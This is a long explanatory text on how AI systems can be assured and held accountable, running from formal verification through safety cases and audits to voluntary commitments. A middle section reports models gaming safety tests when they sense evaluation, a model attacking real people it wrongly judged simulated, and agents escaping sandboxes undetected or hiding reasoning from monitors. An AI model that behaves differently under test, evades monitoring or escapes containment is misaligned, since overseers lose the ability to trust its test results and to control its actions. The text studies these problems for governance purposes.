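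Neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary programs because their behaviour comes from huge numbers of learned values rather than steps written by a programmer. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, but each network had only 300 neurons. Newer tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, but mostly to prove narrow properties for inputs close to a given one. Large language models are far beyond the reach of these tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests such models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

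### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way of getting proofs about powerful AI without having to understand its insides. Their proposal has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
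- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would contain equations for how current flows through the lines, and the specification might be that no line ever exceeds its rated load. A switching plan that the AI proposes takes effect only if the verifier can prove that it keeps every line within its limit. The proof doesn't require understanding how the AI works internally. If the verifier finds no proof, a simpler backup controller takes over.

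The paper grades each component on a scale. World models range from a learned simulator that nobody can inspect to models that experts have audited or derived from physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing, at level 1, to a proof short enough for a person to read, at level 10, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. The specification is often the hardest part. The paper's example is a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. For the hiring tool, "qualified" is hard to define for the same reasons.

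Critics object that such a proof covers only a model of the world, not the world itself. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 10,000, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000, so a long-running system needs an extremely accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

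That last reply is the best of the three, because a regulator can dispute a written assumption. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because a system planning one attack needs to predict only what matters for that attack, while the proposal's world model has to cover every effect relevant to safety. People are especially hard to model. The paper suggests listing a range of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them. This is sound, but a wide enough range would leave the AI with very few actions the verifier could approve.

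Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, first run by Dalrymple and now by Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors. The programme originally aimed to show frontier AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled its plan to fund a team building specialised AI for the purpose because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The agency later dropped a planned funding call for control of physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects, worth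 £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. One aim is to contain AI agents, but most of the effort has shifted from proving things about AI to using AI to prove things about other systems.

### Cheaper proofs and the choice of what to prove

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of hard theorems. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small program called a kernel checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap. Failed attempts waste only computing time. If the same skill carries over to software, a proof like seL4's, which took 20 person-years, could require much less labor, and people could prove properties of programs that were previously too large to attempt.

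But somebody still has to write the specification. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that its output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could easily prove that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Likewise, a hiring tool that rejects everyone meets a requirement to give men and women identical scores. An AI could also prove that the care robot always obeys its rule about assent, but the robot would then never call for help when a person is unconscious and cannot assent.

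Ammann expects that as proving scales up, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. Her programme therefore funds tools that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions. She also notes that whoever receives a proof needs a good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. An employer with a proof about version 4 of the hiring tool has no guarantee if the vendor installs version 5 without saying so.

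### Differential privacy

Some mathematical guarantees avoid the problem of modelling the whole world by covering a single property. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person from what a system releases. A randomised procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

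Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, including someone's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. That factor is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1, but nearly 3,000 if ε is 8. A vendor that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε has therefore promised very little.

A survey can achieve differential privacy with coin flips. Each applicant is asked whether she has ever lost a job, and flips a coin in private. On heads she tells the truth, and on tails she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has lost a job answers "yes" three-quarters of the time, and someone who hasn't does so a quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε, its natural logarithm, is about 1.1. A single answer reveals little about the applicant, but the surveyor can still estimate the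 overall share who have lost a job. To train a neural network with the same kind of guarantee, developers cap each record's influence on each update and add random noise.

The guarantee is unusual and valuable because it holds whatever else an attacker knows. But it depends on what counts as one record. An applicant who appears in ten records gets ten times the ε, and the ε of repeated releases about the same people also adds up. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, with a total ε of 19.61 for the data used to draw electoral districts, which is a weak guarantee in the worst case. Google's VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, has an ε of 2, but Google rated it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its ε applies to a single passage of 1,024 word fragments, so a fact that recurs in many passages gets less protection.

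Protecting privacy can also make a system less fair. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for groups with little data. A hiring tool that met its privacy guarantee might therefore be less accurate for minority applicants.

### Certified robustness

A certificate of robustness is a guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter a classifier's answer for a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, obtains one by adding random noise to many copies of the input and letting the classifier vote on them. The certified radius is

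R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p_A is the winning answer's share of the vote and p_B is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance along the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the vote splits 99% to 1%, the radius R is about 1.16, and no smaller change to the input can alter the result. A closer vote gives a smaller radius. Because the shares are estimated from samples, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

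On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of 0.5. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over a typical image alters every value by about a third of one brightness step, which nobody could see.

For the hiring tool, such a certificate could show that faint speckles on a scanned CV won't change the decision. It would not cover a change from "managed a team" to "led a team", because no small numerical change turns one phrase into the other. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Robin Jia and colleagues certified text classifiers against swaps from a fixed list of similar words, but no list can cover every way an applicant might reword her CV. A certificate also doesn't show whether the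 original decision was right.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, works with a model of any size because it uses only the model's outputs. It replaces a single answer with a set C of answers and guarantees that

Pr(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new case, Y is its true answer and α is the error rate that the user will accept. Suppose the hiring tool predicts each recruit's performance rating after a year. The vendor takes 99 past recruits whom it did not use in training and ranks the tool's errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 0.8 points, the vendor reports every new prediction as a range of 0.8 points either side. The true rating will then fall inside the range at least 90% of the time.

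This holds however bad the tool is, because a bad tool gets wider ranges. But the new case and the past ones must be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same population in no particular order. Hiring violates this condition because the vendor has ratings only for people the employer hired, while the tool scores everyone who applies.

The 90% is also an average. With 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, coverage of 95% in group A and 82.5% in group B would satisfy the formula. The vendor can aim for 90% in each group by calibrating them separately, if it has enough past cases from both.

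### What a clean test can show

Most evidence about large AI systems comes from testing. If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians use that value as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of a system that has passed all n trials, because a system with a higher failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time.

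After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 0.1%, and at a million uses a day that would mean 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of ten applications are much closer to ten trials than to 3,000. And the failure rate for one kind of application can exceed the bound for applications overall. If only 30 of the 3,000 test applications were scanned images, and the tool read them all correctly, it might still fail on nearly 10% of scans.

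The bound can stop holding when use differs from the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that might cover a million miles without trouble, after which other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The hiring tool could have a similar problem if applicants began writing their CVs with chatbots. Deliberate attackers are a worse problem, because they choose the inputs on which the system fails. The paper notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got round its safeguards within a day.

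### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The trials then bound only its failure rate in tests, and its failure rate in use may be different. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests and behaved differently during them, but a language model can learn to do this without anyone intending it. If a hiring tool built on such a model received two CVs in one batch that were identical except for the names, it might treat the pair as a bias audit and score them more carefully than usual.

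Leading models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI found in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

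The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The previous version cheated in 57% of runs without that line and 53% with it. The study was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

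*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong. A test score can therefore be too high or too low, and a vendor cannot correct it by assuming that models always behave better when watched.

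Developers can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its results, but they don't always report it. Anthropic analyzed Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how much safer or less safe those choices made the model look.

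A model may also wrongly believe that a real situation is a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as unreal.

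If tests before release can't settle how a model will behave, developers can monitor it in use, often by having another model review its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI technical report, December 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning would miss all of that work.

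AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards and refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions. Monitoring is therefore useful, but a vendor can't rely on it to make up for every weakness in its tests.

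### Safety cases

Since no single kind of evidence is enough for a large system, developers increasingly combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Britain has required safety cases for offshore installations since the 1990s, following the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. A fragment for the hiring tool, with invented figures, might read:

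> The claim is that the tool will misread no more than 1 in 500 applications in this employer's warehouse recruitment next year. Staff checked 3,000 randomly chosen applications from last year and found no misreadings, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000. To make the test realistic, the applications went through the live system, unmarked and mixed with real ones. The vendor will compare file types and languages every month and suspend the tool if the mix shifts by more than 10%. The misreading rate will therefore at most double, which keeps it within 1 in 500.

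Setting out the argument this way makes its weak point easy to find. Suppose 1% of next year's applicants send handwritten pages, which the tool cannot read. That shift in the mix of documents is too small for the vendor to suspend the tool, but the misreading rate rises to 1 in 100, five times the limit. The vendor would need evidence about new kinds of document, or a lower trigger for suspending the tool.

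Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies a similar structure to a much larger question, whether its models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The argument has eight main claims, several with sub-claims. Two of the main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, which would weaken any claim that relies on their good behaviour in tests.

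Doubt also accumulates over a long argument. In the hiring example, the test result has 95% confidence. A reader who is 90% sure of each of the other two pieces of evidence, and treats all three as independent, should be only about 77% sure that the argument holds. Anthropic mostly expresses its confidence in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which can't be multiplied. It also claims to have considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and no test can establish that.

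The most serious criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, as Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the document full of errors and blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Outside reviewers can help, but they may see only what the developer has written. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for example, is based on the company's report alone.

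Leveson's remedy is to have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. An employer buying the hiring tool could pay a second team to argue, from the same logs the vendor used, that the tool will break the 1-in-500 limit, and read both arguments before signing. A team rewarded for finding faults would have a good reason to test the tool on handwritten pages.

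## Internal safeguards and voluntary commitments

The people best placed to find faults in a hiring tool usually work for its vendor, which has the code, the training data and the logs. Many proposals for responsible AI therefore rely on developers to check themselves by keeping records, running audits and publishing promises. A company can start without waiting for a new law, but it can also stop, and outsiders may never find out.

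### Three levels of practice

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sorts such measures by who carries them out. In a 2021 article for Communications of the ACM, he makes 15 recommendations, five at each of three levels.

| Level | Aim | Recommended practices |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Reliable systems | Audit trails; workflows suited to machine learning; testing; bias testing; interfaces that explain results |
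| Organisation | A safety culture | Leaders' commitment; hiring and training for safety; reports of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards |
| Industry | Trustworthy certification | Government regulation; audits by accounting firms; insurance; civil society groups; professional bodies and research institutes |

An audit trail works like an aircraft's flight recorder. The hiring tool's team would log every score with the software version and settings that produced it, so that an investigator could later reconstruct how a rejection came about. At the next level, the company would hold a monthly meeting to discuss near misses, such as a recruiter noticing just before a deadline that the tool had ranked every scanned CV last.

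Shneiderman reports sceptics' doubts about all three levels. Teams may see careful practice as a luxury when the technology moves so fast, a company's commitment may fade under competitive pressure, and industry insiders may push professional bodies towards weak standards. He suggests that companies address the doubt about their commitment with annual safety reports, standard measures and independent oversight. But independent oversight belongs to the third level, the only one at which outsiders can impose requirements on a company. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a later account of the scheme, treats government regulation as a separate fourth level.

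His best example of outside pressure is the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that got large technology companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their facial recognition products within two years. Outsiders could run those products on photographs they chose and publish the error rates. A rejected job applicant can't test a hiring tool this way, because she sees at most one result from it.

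### Claims that outsiders can check

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, start from the outsider's difficulty. They want developers to make *verifiable claims*, which they define as falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence and argument. "We take fairness seriously" is not such a claim. "Last quarter the tool accepted qualified women and qualified men at the same rate" is one, provided that somebody else can see the records. They recommend work on ten mechanisms, in three groups:

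- *Institutions:* audits by third parties; red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave; bounties for anyone who finds bias or safety flaws; and sharing of information about incidents.
- *Software:* audit trails; interpretability, which means methods for understanding how a model works; and machine learning that protects privacy.
- *Hardware:* secure chips; precise measurement of the computing power a project uses; and public funding of computing power for academics.

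The last item is on the list because academics can't check companies' reported results without the money to run large experiments themselves. Brundage and colleagues compare the list to aviation, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, norms and institutions around it rather than its advertising about safety, but they concede that verification alone isn't enough. Some important claims can't be verified, and developers need outside bodies to give them the right incentives.

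A vendor that expects bad results has the least reason to adopt these mechanisms. Still, a buyer can learn more from them than from a signature on a code of ethics, because a bad vendor has more to lose by adopting them than a good one does. If one vendor lets an auditor examine its acceptance rates and its rival refuses, the employer has some evidence about the quality of both.

### An internal audit, step by step

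Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out how a company can audit its own product before launch. Most of them worked at Google. The auditors are employees, separate from the product team, and they judge the product against principles the company has already declared. The audit has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, which principles apply and whom it might harm. They write an ethical review, with help from outside experts and marginalised groups, and a social impact assessment. For the hiring tool, this is where someone should ask about people who took years off to care for a parent.
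2. **Mapping.** They record who built which part of the system and interview those people. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineers' method of listing the ways a product could fail and what would follow from each.
3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the necessary documents exist. These include a datasheet, which describes how the team gathered the training data, and a model card, which gives a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. If documents are missing, the auditors may make the product team write them.
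4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, beginning with the failures they consider most important, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. They might give the hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and compile a file from which a reader could reconstruct the main decisions. Managers then decide whether to launch, change or abandon the product.

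Raji and colleagues audit two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that it works less well for some groups, and the remedies are more varied training photographs and a trigger that stays off until the customer turns it on. The other is a tool that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child dead, so the company may cancel the project as a result of the audit.

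Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that companies usually withhold from outsiders as trade secrets, and they can act before anyone is harmed. But the procedure doesn't specify how close to equal a system's performance across groups must be, which Raji and colleagues leave to future standards. A vendor could complete all five stages and still launch the hiring tool with group B's selection rate at 76% of group A's.

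The auditors also depend on the company they audit, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. Two of those colleagues, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Two months later Google fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct. Neither dispute concerned an audit of this kind, but an internal auditor who wants to stop a profitable launch would also have to consider the risk of losing their job.

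### How concerns get lost

An audit can examine only the concerns that somebody raises. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) dispute the common explanation that a company's products depart from its principles because staff don't know the principles or don't comply with them. They interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, a field in which nearly everyone shares an ethical purpose. They found that a concern could disappear at four points.

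Some people never perceive a concern. One interviewee, who worked on investigations, had almost nothing to say when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling. Others perceive a concern but give it little weight. A specialist in dark-web intelligence cared about data protection law only as far as securing the data already collected, because finding victims mattered more.

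Some people want to act on their concerns but can't. A researcher building a tool to detect forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with its future users, but the fellowship funding the work provided neither the money nor the mandate. A concern may also shape a design that nobody then uses or maintains. One chatbot for people at risk of exploitation is a successful example. Its designers assumed that an abuser might be watching the screen, so the chatbot has no user accounts, resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly.

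Each kind of loss needs a different remedy. Ethics training might help an engineer who has never thought about career gaps, though talking to carers would probably help more. Training would do nothing for an engineer who knows about the problem but has no budget to fix it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also want teams to record the options they rejected, including data they chose not to collect, because nobody can see those choices in the finished product.

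The study relies on interviewees' own accounts and a small, deliberately varied sample, so it can show how concerns disappear but not how often. Individual duties are still relevant, because two interviewees recognised ethical questions but passed them on, one to whoever applies the technology and the other to the courts. In both cases, it would be sensible to give a named person the duty to answer.

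### The White House commitments

Public promises might put more pressure on a company than internal procedures. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to red-team their models, help people identify AI-generated sound and images, and protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's permission. The government set no penalties for breaking the commitments and created no means of monitoring them.

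Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's public disclosures up to the end of 2024 for evidence, both by hand and with an AI search tool. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

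The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Half the companies scored zero on bounties for outsiders who report flaws, a mechanism that Brundage and colleagues had recommended. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but companies without models that generate either often passed automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

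A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security arrangements. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also do not measure what a company would have done without the commitments. The 53% is therefore best read as a measure of how much companies have disclosed to the public.

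The two researchers who did the scoring initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their yes-or-no judgements, largely because the commitments were vague and the companies' documents uneven. If two people using the same rubric can't agree whether a company has "empowered" its safety team, the company and its critics are unlikely to agree either. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show success, fit each company's actual business, and require, for example, a public report after six months.

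### Safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models have since made more detailed promises in *safety frameworks*. In such a document, a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for, what result would cross a threshold and what it will do then. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised to write more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compare twelve, including these four as they stood at the time:

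| Developer | Dangers covered | What happens at the highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High": add safeguards and security controls. "Critical": halt development until they meet a stricter standard |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks | "High": do not release. "Critical": stop development |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | "High" or "Critical": further review and mitigation |
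| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale | Level 5: detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee |

Frameworks sometimes affect what developers do. In 2025, several developers added stronger safeguards as a precaution because new models had triggered early warnings or because they could not rule out a dangerous ability. This is the best evidence in the frameworks' favour, because nobody forced the developers to act.

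Bengio and colleagues nevertheless consider the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers comply, there are no standardised external audits, and most frameworks lack the explicit numerical risk limits common in aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gave low marks, which they acknowledge may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has done it.

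Safety frameworks also offer little to a job applicant who faces discrimination. Only two of the twelve that Bengio and colleagues compare, NVIDIA's and Cohere's, list unlawful discrimination among the risks covered. OpenAI's public language fits this pattern. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) found "ethics" or a related word in only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website, while "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. A company can work on discrimination without using the word "ethics", so these counts show only how OpenAI describes its concerns.

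### Changes that developers don't announce

Developers can rewrite their own voluntary frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who had to act, or what the developer would disclose. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

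Eight of the twelve revisions came with a published account of what had changed. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 64% were either missing from the account or only partly announced, such as by a statement that safeguard requirements had become "less prescriptive" without saying which ones. The accounts didn't mention 30% of the changes even in general terms. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

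A reader could miss that Google DeepMind has made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less specific. The old version referred to acceleration from 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as the example. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no figure, yet the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could have tried to check the old threshold, but would struggle to say what counts as crossing the new one.

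Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. In their accounts, 70% of weakenings were not fully identified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. With those included, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. Counting changes also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a promise to halt development.

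The reliability of these figures depends on how the entries were coded. A model from Anthropic's Claude family coded them first, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. The same model then repeated the full coding three times, and new copies of it recoded the 249 disputed entries without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Zhu made the final decisions, and no other person coded any entries independently.

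The two other models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed materially and how. They agreed much less on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. On the sample, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. It therefore looks safe to conclude that developers leave a large share of changes unclear, but not that the exact figure is 64%. The models also coded documents from their own maker, Anthropic, which could have biased them, but its two coded revisions, at 56% and 67%, were close to the average.

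Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write announcements may just be more eager to describe what they have added. The proposed remedy would take little effort, as developers would either list every material change and its direction or publish a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its framework, but it didn't for the largest one, and in its account of that revision it did not fully identify 58 of 86 material changes. California and the EU now attach legal duties to these documents, but Zhu finds that neither requires such a list.

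### Binding a company without an AI law

General law can already hold a company to some of its promises, most directly when they are written into a contract. In the early 1990s the English council of St Albans sued the computer company ICL over faulty software that had overstated the local population, which led the council to set a local tax too low. The council won, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal upheld most of the damages and refused to let ICL rely on a clause that capped its liability at £100,000. An employer whose hiring tool fails a test agreed in the contract could sue on the same basis, though courts sometimes enforce caps on liability.

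A promise on a company's website is hard to enforce as a contract. Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to the US space agency NASA for security research, despite a privacy statement on its website, and passengers sued. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed their contract claim, holding that a general statement of policy is not a contract and noting that the passengers did not claim to have read it. A job applicant who relied on a vendor's published AI principles would probably get the same result.

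The applicant is also not a party to the contract between the vendor and the employer. Under the English Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, however, an outsider can enforce a contract term if the contract expressly allows it and identifies her by name or as a member of a class. The drafter could therefore add the sentence "Any applicant whom the tool scores may enforce this clause." Vendors will resist this because thousands of applicants could then bring claims, not just the employer.

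Governments buy so much that they have more bargaining power than most employers, but they have used it cautiously. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, in The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent*, searched the database of 634 soft-law programmes for mentions of procurement and found them in only 44. Of the 86 relevant statements, 66% were about improving purchasing processes and 27% were about protecting rights. Most were recommendations by governments for their own use, which bind vendors only if officials write them into a tender or contract.

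The wording then has to be exact. The Dutch province of North Holland once invited bids to supply coffee machines and required bidders to meet criteria of "socially responsible business". In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that this condition was too unclear. The province could prefer fair-trade coffee, but it had to spell out the criteria behind the label it wanted. A city that asks for "ethical AI" invites the same objection, which it could avoid by asking for quarterly acceptance rates by group. Losing bidders can also help enforce a public tender's conditions by challenging an award to a rival that didn't meet them.

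Consumer-protection law applies even where there is no contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by making factual claims without adequate evidence. It accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of advertising its product as free of gender and racial bias without the evidence to support this. An order that became final in January 2025 bars the company from making such claims without reliable tests. IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, but courts have upheld the underlying rule. In 2015 a federal appeals court largely upheld the FTC's finding that the juice company POM Wonderful had deceived consumers with health claims that its studies did not support.

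Statements of values carry less legal risk for a company than factual claims. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, who had publicly promoted the company's ethics code, resigned for breaking it. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017, reasoning that a code of ethics expresses aspirations and does not state as fact that everyone follows it. The case concerned misleading investors, but the same distinction matters in advertising. A vendor that claims "zero bias" takes a legal risk that it could almost entirely avoid by saying it is "committed to fairness".

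Deception law can therefore encourage companies to be vague, so employers have to insist on specific claims. If a salesperson says that the hiring tool treats men and women equally, the employer should have that claim written into the contract before signing, with a measure and a threshold. Many software contracts state that the written document is the entire agreement, which can leave the buyer unable to enforce anything the salesperson said.

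## Writing duties into law: the EU AI Act

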